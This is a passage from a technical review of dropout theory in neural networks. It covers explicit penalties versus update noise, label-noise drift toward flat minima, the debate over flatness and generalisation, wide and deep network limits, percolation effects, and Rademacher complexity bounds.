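Wei and colleagues restored the performance by putting the missing noise back in two ways. The first takes the difference between the gradients for two fresh masks, which has mean zero and twice the covariance of the update noise in ordinary dropout. Multiplying this difference by $\sqrt{\tfrac12(1-\tfrac1k)}$ and adding it to $\hat g_k$ brings the total covariance back to that of ordinary dropout. The second, whose results are in the table, simulates the noise using the expansion that gave the approximate penalty. The noise is the single-mask gradient of the expansion's first-order term, $\sum_j \frac{\partial\ell}{\partial h_j}\delta_j$,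 which averages to zero over masks.

At $k = 32$, dropout keeps about 68% of its reduction in perplexity on Penn Treebank and 87% on WikiText-2. The explicit penalty therefore has the larger effect, though the effect of the update noise is still substantial. The simulated versions don't exactly reproduce what they replace. The approximate penalty alone does better than dropout with 32 masks, and on WikiText-2 the penalty with noise beats ordinary dropout by more than 6 perplexity points.

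The effect disappeared on the full WikiText-103. A transformer reached perplexities of 23.39, 23.13 and 23.14 for $k = 1$, 2 and 4. A QRNN, a recurrent network that trains faster than an LSTM, even improved with more masks, from 34.24 at $k = 1$ to 32.74 at $k = 4$. When Wei and colleagues trained the transformer on a fifth of the data, the perplexities were 46.05, 46.07 and 47.40 for the same values of $k$.

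They conclude that how much update noise matters depends on dataset size. The comparison between the full dataset and a fifth of it supports this, but only through the result at $k = 4$. The comparison with the LSTMs is harder to interpret because the transformer used $p = 0.1$, which makes its variance factor $p/(1-p)$ six times smaller.

### A modified loss for steps of finite size

A formula for the effect of the noise would show when to expect it. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, derive one by comparing gradient descent with a smooth path. Suppose the weights move continuously down the gradient of some function $F$. After a short time $\eta$ they are at

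$$w - \eta\nabla F + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla^2F\,\nabla F,$$

up to terms of order $\eta^3$. One step of gradient descent lacks the last term. Since $\nabla^2F\,\nabla F = \frac12\nabla\|\nabla F\|^2$, the smooth path on the modified loss $F + \frac\eta4\|\nabla F\|^2$ cancels that term and ends where the step ends. Zhang and Xu apply this to the loss for one mask and then average over masks:

$$L_S(w) + P(w) + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}_m\|\nabla L_S(w; m)\|^2.$$

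Despite the paper's title, the second term is the explicit penalty, and it doesn't depend on the learning rate. The third term vanishes as $\eta$ goes to zero. It equals $\frac\eta4$ times the sum of $\|\nabla(L_S + P)\|^2$ and the trace of the covariance of the update noise. The squared gradient norm would be there even without noise.

The final averaging is approximate. With a fresh mask at every step, the average update in one step is exactly $-\eta\nabla(L_S+P)$, however large the noise, so the covariance term can't shift the average weights within that step. The derivation also assumes squared loss, a single output and dropout only on the last hidden layer.

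Experiments are a better guide to the size of the third term. Zhang and Xu trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on the first 1,000 MNIST digits. At a small learning rate, test accuracy was 79% without dropout and over 88% with it, and replacing dropout with the explicit penalty $P$ gave about the same accuracy. Adding only the third term to ordinary training helped marginally, even at a learning rate ten times larger, so $P$ accounted for nearly all of dropout's benefit in this experiment.

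This is compatible with the LSTM results. The third term grows with the learning rate, and Wei and colleagues used a rate of 30 (with a cap on the gradient's length), compared with 0.005 and 0.05 here. Their networks also had dropout in many places instead of one.

### Aligned units and flatter minima

Zhang and Xu also found that in networks trained with dropout, the incoming weight vectors of hidden units tend to line up in a few directions, which they call condensation. A network whose hidden units all have weight vectors pointing in one of two directions behaves roughly like a much narrower network.

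The explicit penalty gives a simple reason. Suppose two ReLU units must together output $(2, 4)$ on two training examples. If they contribute $(2, 1)$ and $(0, 3)$, the sum of squares is $5 + 9 = 14$. If each contributes $(1, 2)$, it is $5 + 5 = 10$. The penalty is lowest when both contributions are proportional to the target. If both units are active on both examples, their incoming weights then point the same way.

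In one experiment, a network of 1,000 tanh units learned a function made from two such units. Without dropout, the weights stayed close to their random starting values, and the fitted curve oscillated between the training points. With dropout at $p = 0.1$, the weights gathered in a few directions and the curve was smoother. Training with $P$ instead of dropout had the same effect, while noise from batches of two examples did not. So condensation, too, is mainly evidence about the penalty. Zhang and Xu saw the same tendency in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where dropout acted in many layers and their derivation doesn't apply.

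Dropout gave a flatter minimum and better test accuracy in all four networks tested. Flatness was measured by moving the trained weights in a random direction and recording how fast the training loss rose.

| Network and data | No dropout | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| VGG-9, 2,048 CIFAR-10 images | 59.2% | 60.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 34.1% | 54.7% |
| Transformer, 2,048 translation examples | 34.7% | 49.3% |

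The large gain on CIFAR-100 owes something to a weak baseline, since the network without dropout that Srivastava and colleagues trained on those images reached 56.5%. And because dropout changed flatness and accuracy together, the experiment can't show that one caused the other. Zhang and Xu do prove a link from the penalty to flatness in a two-layer ReLU network. If training has reached zero loss and the penalty can still fall, then following $L_S + P$ at first reduces the trace of the Hessian. (The Hessian here is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights, and its trace is a common measure of sharpness.)

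### Estimating the regulariser from trained weights

Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, try to measure the combined effect of dropout's penalty and its noise without deriving either. If the trained weights minimise $L_S + R$ for some unknown regulariser $R$, the gradient of $R$ must cancel that of the training loss, so one can choose a family of candidates for $R$ and fit its coefficients by regression. The method recovered known penalties in test cases. A version that follows the weights during training also recovered the factor $\eta/4$ in the modified loss of ordinary gradient descent.

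They fitted a ridge penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ to dropout networks trained on MNIST. In narrow networks the estimated $\lambda$ rose at high dropout rates, as one might expect, but in wider ones it was generally smaller and often stayed flat or fell. The fit explained only a small part of the loss gradient, and retraining with the fitted penalty instead of dropout did not match dropout's test performance.

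The failure is due more to the choice of candidate than to the method. Dropout's penalty multiplies outgoing weights by activations, so a single ridge coefficient was unlikely to describe it. A more informative test would fit the exact two-layer penalty and the noise term of the modified loss together, which the method allows as long as their gradients are not too similar.

### Label noise and the drift along a valley

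The cleanest evidence that update noise can regularise comes from label noise in regression, where the explicit penalty is constant. A network with more weights than examples usually has a connected set of solutions with zero training loss. Ordinary gradient descent stops at the first solution it reaches, but with label noise the weights keep drifting slowly along the set.

A model with two weights shows why. Let $z$ be the position along a valley of zero-loss solutions and $v$ the distance from its floor. The model has one training example and outputs $y + \sqrt{\kappa(z)}\,v$, so its loss is $\frac12\kappa(z)v^2$, and $\kappa(z)$ is the curvature across the valley at $z$. If each step adds a random $\varepsilon$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ to the label, $v$ changes by

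$$v \leftarrow v - \eta\big(\kappa v - \sqrt{\kappa}\,\varepsilon\big).$$

The noise pushes $v$ off the floor and the loss pulls it back. At a fixed $z$, its variance settles at $\eta\sigma^2/(2-\eta\kappa)$, which is about $\eta\sigma^2/2$ for a small learning rate. The average gradient along the valley is $\frac12\kappa'(z)\,\mathbb{E}[v^2]$, so each step moves $z$ by about

$$-\eta\cdot\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4}\,\kappa'(z).$$

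The weights therefore drift to where the valley is wider. This drift is slow because the movement per step is proportional to $\eta^2$.

Blanc and colleagues, in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved the first general theorem of this kind. For small learning rates, label noise holds the weights near a zero-loss solution only if no small move within the zero-loss set reduces

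$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_w f_w(x_i)\|^2.$$

If the loss is half the squared error, this equals the trace of the Hessian at zero training loss. The theorem applies to any architecture with smooth activation functions.

In one of their experiments, the task is to recover a hidden $100\times100$ matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 random linear measurements. The model is $UU^\top$, where $U$ is a full $100\times100$ matrix of weights, so the model can fit the measurements in many ways. The training error fell to zero with or without label noise. The test error also fell to zero with label noise, though much later, but it stayed large without it. In this model the trace of the Hessian is on average proportional to the nuclear norm of $UU^\top$, and penalising that norm favours low-rank matrices like the hidden one.

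For two-layer ReLU networks with one input, Blanc and colleagues prove that the same quantity favours curves that switch between bending upwards and bending downwards as few times as the data allow. Zhang and Xu later proved a matching result for dropout's explicit penalty, so in this case two different mechanisms favour the same simple functions.

The first theorem has a serious limit, which Damian and colleagues point out: it follows the weights over a distance of only about $\eta^{0.4}$, too short to change the predictions. They extend the analysis to the whole drift. With batch size $B$ and $\lambda = \eta\sigma^2/B$, label noise acts like the regularised loss $L_S + \lambda R$, where

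$$R(w) = -\frac{1}{2\eta}\sum_i\ln\Big(1-\frac{\eta\lambda_i}{2}\Big) \approx \frac14\sum_i\lambda_i,$$

and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. The approximation holds for small learning rates and gives the same factor of a quarter as the valley model. At larger rates, sharp directions cost extra. If $\eta\lambda_i = 1$, for example, the exact term is 39% larger than $\lambda_i/4$.

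The proof splits the weights into a smooth path down the regularised loss, a random oscillation around it and a small error. Averaging the curvature over the oscillation produces $R$. The theorem guarantees that training comes close to a point where the gradient of $\frac1\lambda L_S + R$ is nearly zero, within a number of steps polynomial in the desired accuracy. It doesn't guarantee that the weights stay near that point. It assumes a smooth model, a learning rate safely below 2 divided by a bound on the largest eigenvalue, and initial weights with a loss near zero.

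### Dropout and label noise compared

*Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier, 2024) treats dropout and label noise in one framework. Near the zero-loss set, the average step combines the gradient of the training loss, which keeps the weights on the set, with the gradient of the explicit penalty, which can push them along it. For noise of small variance $\sigma^2$, the penalty term has size $\eta\sigma^2$, so the drift along the set takes on the order of $1/(\eta\sigma^2)$ steps. Dropout is an example of such noise, with $\sigma^2 = p/(1-p)$.

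For label noise the second part is zero, leaving only the slower effect of the fluctuations, which takes about $1/(\eta^2\sigma^2)$ steps. With $\eta = \sigma^2 = 0.01$ and ignoring constants, the effect takes 10,000 steps for dropout and a million for label noise. Random batches cause no drift on either timescale, because at zero training loss every example's gradient is zero and the choice of examples makes no difference.

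In the paper's simplest model, the two kinds of noise can push training towards opposite solutions. The model is a linear regression in which each coefficient is a difference of squares, $\beta_j = u_j^2 - v_j^2$, and training adjusts $u_j$ and $v_j$. For the earlier single example, $x = (1, 2)$ with $y = 3$, zero loss means $\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 = 3$.

- Dropout on the inputs adds $\sigma^2\sum_j\beta_j^2x_j^2 = \sigma^2(\beta_1^2 + 4\beta_2^2)$ to the average loss. Among the zero-loss solutions this is smallest at $\beta = (1.5, 0.75)$, where each feature contributes 1.5 to the prediction.
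- Label noise favours a small trace of the Hessian, which is proportional to $\sum_j(u_j^2+v_j^2)x_j^2$. For a given $\beta_j$, the smallest possible $u_j^2 + v_j^2$ is $|\beta_j|$, so the quantity to minimise is $|\beta_1| + 4|\beta_2|$. It equals 4.5 at $(1.5, 0.75)$ but only 3 at the minimum, $\beta = (3, 0)$.

Dropout spreads the prediction across the features, whereas label noise puts it all on one. (Shalova and colleagues give both penalties with half the correct constant, but this doesn't change where the minima are.) Damian and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by HaoChen and others that is consistent with this. In a model with the same kind of squared weights, label noise recovers the true coefficient vector when it has few non-zero entries.

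The framework assumes a smooth zero-loss set, a loss that rises quadratically away from it, and a learning rate that tends to zero. For dropout, the noise must also tend to zero. The framework covers ordinary on-off dropout in this linear model and in networks with one hidden layer, but the theorem for deeper networks requires Gaussian multiplicative noise. In the limit, dropout's drift comes entirely from the explicit penalty, because the update noise becomes negligible over $1/(\eta\sigma^2)$ steps. The theory therefore does not cover the extra gain that Wei and colleagues measured at $p = 0.4$.

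### Noise that cancels itself

Noise added to the gradient can also produce the faster drift, if each step takes back the noise of the step before. To see how, add fresh noise $\xi_k$ to the weights only while computing the gradient, so that $w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\nabla L_S(w_k + \xi_k)$. The perturbed weights $\tilde w_k = w_k + \xi_k$ then follow

$$\tilde w_{k+1} = \tilde w_k - \eta\nabla L_S(\tilde w_k) + (\xi_{k+1} - \xi_k).$$

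Consecutive noise terms are anticorrelated because $\xi_{k+1}$ is added in one step and subtracted in the next. After $k$ steps they sum to only $\xi_k - \xi_0$, whereas the variance of a sum of independent terms would keep growing.

According to *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025), Orvieto and colleagues showed in 2022 that this method penalises the trace of the Hessian. Expanding the average of $L_S(w+\xi)$ to second order gives the same result, $L_S + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\mathrm{Tr}\,\nabla^2L_S$. The apparent update noise for $\tilde w$ is therefore an explicit penalty for $w$, and Shalova and colleagues accordingly find that it acts on the fast time scale. Independent Gaussian noise, which Neelakantan and colleagues added to the gradient, acts on the slow time scale and also makes the weights wander at random among the solutions.

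### Do flat minima generalise better?

Several of these results conclude that training reaches a flat minimum, and many papers then assume that flat minima generalise well. Dinh and colleagues raised the best-known objection in 2017. As *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) describes it, multiplying one layer's weights in a two-layer ReLU network by $\alpha$ and dividing the other's by $\alpha$ changes the sharpness arbitrarily but leaves every prediction the same.

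A single ReLU unit shows this. Let the network output $u\,\mathrm{ReLU}(vx)$, with one example $x = y = 1$ and loss $\frac12(uv-1)^2$ for positive $v$. Every solution with $uv = 1$ computes the same function and so has the same population risk, but the trace of the Hessian there is $u^2 + v^2$, which is 2 for the weights $(1, 1)$ and 100.01 for $(10, 0.1)$. The objection also applies to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, another common measure of sharpness, and *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) gives it as a reason to doubt that flatness alone predicts generalisation. It also affects Zhang and Xu's comparison, because for fully connected networks they scaled each random direction to the size of each layer's weights, which removes the effect of rescaling a whole layer but not that of rescaling single units.

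One reply is to measure flatness in a way that rescaling can't change. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the example of ASAM, a training method that uses a scale-invariant measure of sharpness, and the paper on Fisher geometry replaces ordinary distance between weights by one based on the Fisher information. Noise that multiplies the weights leads to such a measure by itself. For Gaussian noise on single weights, the penalty is proportional to

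$$\frac12\sum_j w_j^2\,\frac{\partial^2L_S}{\partial w_j^2},$$

which equals 1 at both $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$. Shalova and colleagues note its similarity to "relative flatness", a measure for which Petzka and colleagues proved generalisation benefits in 2021. The resemblance is only partial, since the dropout version keeps just the diagonal terms, so the proof doesn't carry over automatically.

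The drift results can also be defended against Dinh and colleagues' argument, which shows that the raw trace is a poor way to compare two arbitrary networks. Among all the weights that compute the same function, a process that minimises the trace reaches the flattest. For the single unit with $uv = b$, the smallest trace is $2|b|$, which depends only on the function. Similarly, label noise in the linear model ends up penalising $|\beta_1| + 4|\beta_2|$, which depends on the predictions rather than on how the weights are scaled.

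Whether such a penalty lowers the population risk depends on the true function. If only the first feature matters, the label-noise solution $(3, 0)$ is right and the dropout solution $(1.5, 0.75)$ is wrong, and if both features contribute equally, the reverse is true. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) takes a similar view and argues for judging sharpness by the complexity of the learned function rather than always preferring flat minima.

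## What does dropout do during training in very wide or very deep networks?

In a very wide network with a fixed dropout rate, the explicit penalty can vanish, and dropout then acts as if it only deleted random parts of the gradient. In a very deep, narrow network, the masks can cut every path from input to output, so the network learns nothing about the data in most training steps. These results come from models simple enough to analyse mathematically at each step of training. They describe limits, and it is often unclear how close real networks are to them.

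### Two-layer networks of growing width

Consider a two-layer network whose output is the average contribution of its $N$ hidden units:

$$f(x) = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N a_j(x),$$

where $a_j(x)$ is unit $j$'s activation times its outgoing weight. This is the mean-field scaling. The factor $1/N$ also shrinks each unit's gradient, so training multiplies the gradient by $N$ to compensate. Each unit then moves by an amount of order $\eta$ per step, however wide the network is.

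By the same calculation as for the exact two-layer penalty, the variance of the output under dropout is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_j \frac{p}{1-p}\,a_j(x)^2 = \frac1N\,\frac{p}{1-p}\Big(\frac1N\sum_j a_j(x)^2\Big).$$

The bracket is an average and stays about the same size as the network grows, so the variance shrinks like $1/N$. With squared loss, the explicit penalty is proportional to this variance and shrinks with it.

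The noise in a single unit's update does not shrink. Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025), in *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, prove that for fixed $p$ and $\eta$ the update approaches

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j - \eta\,\frac{m_j}{1-p}\,g_j,$$

where $g_j$ is the rescaled gradient for unit $j$, computed with all units on. This is gradient masking. At $p = 0.5$, each unit stays still half the time and otherwise takes a step twice as long. Only one mask multiplies $g_j$, so there is nothing to average out.

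The penalty persists as $N$ grows only if the average number of active units, $N(1-p)$, stays bounded. An active unit's step, $\eta/(1-p)$, is then of order $N\eta$, so the learning rate $\eta$ must shrink at least as fast as $1/N$ to keep the step bounded. The average number of active units and the step size together distinguish five phases.

| Learning rate $\eta$ | Keep probability $1-p$ | What remains of dropout |
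|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Gradient masking |
| Goes to 0 | Much larger than $\eta$ and $1/N$ | Nothing |
| Goes to 0 | Proportional to $\eta$, much larger than $1/N$ | Gradient masking, with jumps at random times |
| Much smaller than $1/N$ | Of order $1/N$ | Explicit penalty |
| Of order $1/N$ | Of order $1/N$ | Penalty, masking and noise in the output |

The last row is a conjecture supported by an informal argument. A small learning rate alone doesn't preserve the penalty, because at a fixed dropout rate the penalty vanishes for any $\eta$. Chizat and colleagues consider training with learning rates of order $1/N$ too slow for practical use. For anyone who wants the penalty in a wide network, they recommend adding it directly to the loss, which they prove has the same effect as dropout in the fourth row.

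That leaves the question of why gradient masking should help. Their suggestion is that it lets single units take very large steps. To second order, a step lowers the training loss if

$$\eta\Big(B + \frac{C}{1-p}\Big) \le A,$$

where $A$ measures the slope, $B$ the curvature from all units moving together and $C$ the curvature from each unit separately. Chizat and colleagues note that $B$ is usually much larger than $C$. If $A = B = 1$ and $C = 0.01$, for example, the largest safe learning rate is 0.99 without masking and 0.91 at $p = 0.9$. In the second case, an active unit takes a step of size 9.1. This is a statement about training loss, and it doesn't say whether large steps lead to better predictions on new data.

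In an experiment with 4,000 ReLU units and two classes of handwritten digits, gradient masking alone did almost as well as dropout. Using independent masks for the forward and backward passes, which removes the penalty but keeps the noise, did no better than gradient masking alone. Dropout's small advantage therefore seems to come from the penalty.

The theorem assumes squared loss, gradient descent on the whole training set, and contributions $a_j(x)$ that are bounded and vary smoothly with the weights. The conditions on $a_j(x)$ exclude ReLU networks, although Chizat and colleagues expect that a longer proof could relax them. The scaling is at least as important as these assumptions. Under the usual random initialisation, the output behaves like a sum divided by $\sqrt N$ instead of $N$, and the same calculation gives a variance that doesn't shrink with width. This may partly explain why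 the penalty accounted for nearly all of dropout's benefit in Zhang and Xu's network of 1,000 units.

### How long the penalty takes to act

The limits above also assume that training time stays fixed as the width grows. With longer training, the penalty can matter again. When the training loss reaches zero, every $g_j$ is zero and the weights stop changing under gradient masking, but under dropout they keep drifting along the zero-loss solutions.

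Linear networks give an idea of how long this takes. Senen-Cerda and Sanders (2020), in *Asymptotic convergence rate of Dropout on shallow linear neural networks*, study a network with $N$ linear hidden units and one output, on inputs rescaled to be uncorrelated with equal variance. They follow the average gradient in continuous time, without update noise. Near a typical minimum, the distance to the set of minima shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\omega t}$, with

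$$\omega \approx \frac{2p(1-p)}{(1-p)N + p}\,s,$$

where $s$ measures the strength of the linear relation between inputs and output. In a wide network this is about $2ps/N$, so ten times as many units make convergence ten times slower. With $s = 1$ and $N = 100$, the rate is 0.002 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.01 at $p = 0.5$.

The slow part isn't fitting the data. Many combinations of weights fit equally well, and only the penalty favours those in which the units contribute equally. A weak penalty takes a long time to even them out, which is why $\omega$ goes to zero with $p$. Senen-Cerda and Sanders find the fastest convergence at a keep probability of $1/(1+\sqrt N)$, or $p \approx 0.91$ for 100 units. This optimum belongs to the original version of dropout, which doesn't divide by $1-p$. With the division, the factor $1-p$ in the numerator disappears and $\omega$ simply rises with $p$. (For ReLU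 classifiers on well-separated data, Mianjy and Arora prove a convergence rate that doesn't depend on $p$.)

### Wide and deep residual networks

The equivalence with gradient masking also holds for some deep networks. Maass and Chizat (2026), in *Dropout and Random Gradient Masking Are Asymptotically Equivalent in Large ResNets*, consider residual networks with $L$ blocks of $N$ units, where each unit's contribution carries a factor $1/(LN)$. They train two copies from the same starting weights with the same masks, one with dropout and one with gradient masking. With high probability, the weights and internal signals of the two copies differ by at most a constant times

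$$\frac1L + \frac{1}{\sqrt{LN}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The dropout rate stays fixed, and the constant depends on the training time.

Stochastic depth, which drops whole blocks, approaches the same limit more slowly. All units in a block share a mask, so the noise averages out only over the $L$ blocks and the second term becomes $1/\sqrt L$. For a network of 54 blocks this term is 0.14 before multiplying by the unknown constant, so it is hard to say whether the limit describes such a network well. The proof also needs smoothness conditions that standard two-layer blocks don't satisfy, though Maass and Chizat expect the proof to extend to these blocks.

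If the limit approximates real networks well, the usual explanations of dropout don't apply to large networks of this kind. Gradient masking doesn't change the forward pass, so units never train with other units missing, and its average update is the ordinary gradient. Maass and Chizat leave open why gradient masking helps.

This is more puzzling given the result of Clara and colleagues that masking the gradient gives no regularisation in linear regression. But their proof requires a unique solution. A large network has many solutions with zero training loss, so gradient masking could change which one training reaches, although no theorem yet shows that it leads to a better one.

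### A student network that learns from a teacher

Mori and Mignacco take a different limit. Their network has only a few hidden units, while the number of inputs $d$ and the number of training steps grow together. A fixed teacher network with $M$ hidden units labels random Gaussian inputs:

$$y = \sum_{n=1}^M \varphi\Big(\frac{w_n^*\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\Big) + \sigma\zeta,$$

where $\varphi$ is an S-shaped function and $\zeta$ is standard normal label noise. The student has $K$ hidden units of the same form with weight vectors $w_i$. All outgoing weights are fixed at 1.

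The population risk depends on the student's weights only through a few averages, called order parameters:

$$R_{in} = \frac{w_i\cdot w_n^*}{d}, \qquad Q_{ik} = \frac{w_i\cdot w_k}{d}.$$

$R_{in}$ measures how well student unit $i$ matches teacher unit $n$, and $Q_{ik}$ measures the overlap between student units $i$ and $k$. When $d$ is large, random fluctuations average out and both quantities follow ordinary differential equations in the time $t = \text{steps}/d$. Solving these equations gives the risk at every moment of training. The predictions closely match a simulation with 50,000 inputs.

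The start of training, from zero weights, shows why dropout decorrelates the units' errors. Let $R$ be each unit's match with the teacher, $Q$ its squared length and $C$ the overlap between two different units. Then

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{\sqrt2}{\pi}\eta(1-p), \quad \frac{dQ}{dt} = \frac2\pi\eta^2(1-p)\Big(\frac M3+\sigma^2\Big), \quad \frac{dC}{dt} = \frac2\pi\eta^2(1-p)^2\Big(\frac M3+\sigma^2\Big).$$

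A unit learns from an example with probability $1-p$, and two units both learn from it with probability $(1-p)^2$, so the ratio $C/Q$ is $1-p$. At this stage almost all of $Q$ and $C$ comes from errors, so the correlation between two units' errors is also about $1-p$, compared with 1 without dropout. The errors therefore cancel better, but each unit matches the teacher more slowly because $R$ grows in proportion to $1-p$.

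Minimising the early risk balances these effects. The best dropout rate satisfies

$$4(K-1)(1-p)^2 + 3(1-p) = \frac{6M}{\eta(M+3\sigma^2)},$$

or is zero if the solution for $p$ is negative. (The preprint's formula for the early risk swaps two powers of the keep probability, but its formula for the best value is correct.) For two student units, one teacher unit and $\eta = 1$, the results are as follows.

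| Label noise $\sigma$ | Best keep probability | Best dropout rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

The best dropout rate rises with label noise and with the number of student units. But these dropout rates are best only for the given learning rate $\eta$. When Mori and Mignacco tune $\eta$ as well, the best early dropout rate is zero. At $\sigma = 1$, their formulas give a best learning rate of about 0.19. With that learning rate and no dropout, the risk falls about twice as fast as with $\eta = 1$ and the best dropout rate.

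Every training example is new, so the student cannot overfit in the usual sense. Its errors come from updating too much on each noisy label, and a smaller learning rate averages over more labels. At the start of training, dropout partly compensates for a learning rate that is too high, which is a different benefit from narrowing the generalisation gap.

Later in training, the risk reaches a plateau where every student unit matches all teacher units equally. Even with a very small learning rate, some dropout lowers this plateau slightly, and for a student with many units the best dropout rate is 1/12. Too much dropout can trap the student there. When the student and teacher have the same number of units, the student's units specialise on different teacher units only if the keep probability is above a critical value. At low noise, little or no dropout is best throughout training. At high noise,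 a student that never specialises can have a lower risk than one that does.

Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, compute the best schedule for a dropout rate that can change during training. With two student units, one teacher unit and a fixed learning rate $\eta = 1$, the best schedule uses no dropout at first, while the student units quickly approach the teacher, and then raises the rate gradually. With noisier labels, the rise should start earlier and be steeper. Zhuang Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found early dropout useful for image classifiers that underfit. The two results concern different problems, and the theoretical schedule also depends on the learning rate, which was not tuned together with the dropout rate.

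### Signals in deep networks

In deep networks without residual connections, dropout can degrade the signal long before it blocks it. Suppose the same input passes twice through a wide, untrained ReLU network without biases, with independent masks. After one dropout layer, the correlation between the two signals is $1-p$ instead of 1. The layers above partly restore the correlation, and the next masks reduce it again. Eventually it settles at a value that doesn't depend on the inputs, so two passes with the same input end up as correlated as two passes with different inputs.

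Schoenholz and colleagues showed in 2017 that dropout removes the critical choice of initial weights at which information about the inputs can travel arbitrarily deep. Building on this result, *Dropout Universality* (Fernandez Sarmiento, 2026) calculates the depth over which inputs remain distinguishable. At the former critical point, and for a small dropout rate $p$, this depth is proportional to $p^{-1/2}$ for smooth activation functions and $p^{-1/3}$ for ReLU. Reducing the dropout rate by a factor of eight therefore only doubles the depth in a ReLU network.

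At $p = 0.1$, the equations for a ReLU network give a final correlation of about 0.63. The correlation's distance from that value shrinks by roughly a third with each layer, so little remains after ten. The theory describes networks at initialisation, and training can change the weights to preserve more information. Residual connections also change the result. Fernandez Sarmiento uses the theory to argue for concentrating dropout near the input. This helped fully connected networks most consistently and transformers less.

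### When the masks cut every path

Senen-Cerda and Sanders (2025), in *Almost Sure Convergence of Dropout Algorithms for Neural Networks*, prove that dropout training converges at any fixed depth for fully connected networks with smooth activation functions and squared loss, if the algorithm keeps the weights within a bounded region. The weights then approach stationary points of the average dropout loss within that region. The theorem does not cover how fast training converges or how well the network performs on new data.

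Dropout can make training very slow in deep networks. For linear networks shaped like a tree, the convergence rate that Senen-Cerda and Sanders guarantee contains the factor $(1-p)^L$, where $p$ is the probability of dropping a link and $L$ is the number of layers. With ten layers and $p = 0.5$, this factor is about one thousandth. Only one path leads to each leaf of a tree, so a signal gets through only if dropout removes none of the links on that path. Ordinary networks have many alternative paths, and Senen-Cerda and Sanders saw no exponential slowdown in experiments with wide networks and a few dropout layers.

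Devlin and Sanders (2025), in *Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective*, calculate when the alternatives run out. Percolation theory studies whether a path still crosses a network after random deletions. With dropout on $L$ hidden layers of $N$ units, the masks cut every path exactly when they switch off a whole layer. This happens to a given layer with probability $p^N$, so the probability that a path survives is

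$$(1-p^N)^L.$$

If dropout removes each unit with probability $p$, a path through $L$ layers of width $N$ survives when every layer keeps at least one unit, which has probability $(1-p^N)^L$. At $p = 0.5$ and $N = 10$, this is 91% for 100 layers and 38% for 1,000. The critical width is $\ln L/\ln(1/p)$, which is about 10 for 1,000 layers. In very deep networks, a path almost always survives if the width is well above this value and almost never if it is well below. With DropConnect, disconnecting two layers requires dropping all $N^2$ connections between them, so the critical width grows only like $\sqrt{\ln L}$.

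In a network without biases whose activation functions are zero at zero, a step without a surviving path has zero gradient. If $\theta$ is the probability that a path survives and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, Devlin and Sanders prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|w_T - w_0\| \le C\,\theta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t,$$

provided that the average size of the gradient has a bound that doesn't depend on the network's size. For DropConnect with two units per layer, $p = 0.5$ and 160 layers, $\theta$ is at most $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. With a constant learning rate, the number of steps needed to move the weights a given distance grows in proportion to $1/\theta$. If $\eta_t$ shrinks like $1/t$, the sum grows only like $\ln T$, and the number of steps must be exponential in $1/\theta$.

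The theorem also shows why a small gradient doesn't prove that training has succeeded. Senen-Cerda and Sanders bound the number of steps needed to reach a point where the average dropout loss has a small gradient, and their bound improves as $p$ approaches 1. But when few paths survive, the average loss is nearly flat everywhere, so the gradient can be small even if the network has learned nothing.

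If the network has biases, a training step in which dropout leaves no path from input to output can still change the weights. But the output in that step doesn't depend on the input, so the step can only train the network towards a constant output. Devlin and Sanders argue that this should also disrupt training, but they don't prove it.

They also caution that their results don't show that percolation explains slow dropout training in practice, or even that practical networks are in this regime. The formula suggests that most are not, since with 100 units per layer and $p = 0.5$, the chance of dropping every unit in a given layer is about $10^{-30}$. Residual connections remove the problem when dropout acts only inside the residual blocks, because the input can always bypass them.

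## Which theorems bound the test error of networks trained with dropout?

Most theorems that bound test error under dropout cover networks with one hidden layer, and none proves that networks predict better when trained with dropout than without it. The early theorems assume a limit on the size of the weights, which later ones replace with conditions on the noise, the data or the training algorithm. For a dataset the size of MNIST, the most fully worked-out bound is higher than the error of a network that outputs zero for every input.

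### Bounds that assume small weights

With no hidden layer, the role of $p$ takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose that the weight vector has length at most $B$, that every input has length at most $A$, and that dropout replaces $x_i$ by $\tilde x_i = m_i \odot x_i$. For given random signs $\sigma_i$, the weight vector that matches them best points in the direction of $\sum_i\sigma_i\tilde x_i$. The Rademacher complexity is therefore

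$$R = \frac Bn\,\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\sum_i\sigma_i\tilde x_i\Big\| \;\le\; \frac Bn\sqrt{\sum_i\mathbb{E}\|\tilde x_i\|^2} \;\le\; AB\,\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{n}}.$$

The middle step holds because the signs are independent, so cross terms between different examples average to zero. The last step holds because a mask keeps, on average, a fraction $1-p$ of an input's squared length.

Gao and Zhou (2014), in *Dropout Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, extend this to $k$ hidden layers. They limit the length of each first-layer weight vector to $B_0$, and the sum of the absolute weights into any unit of a later layer to $B_1, \dots, B_k$. For the ReLU and other activation functions that are zero at zero and have slope at most 1, their bound is

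$$R \le \frac{A\,B_0B_1\cdots B_k}{\sqrt n}\,(1-p)^{(k+1)/2}.$$

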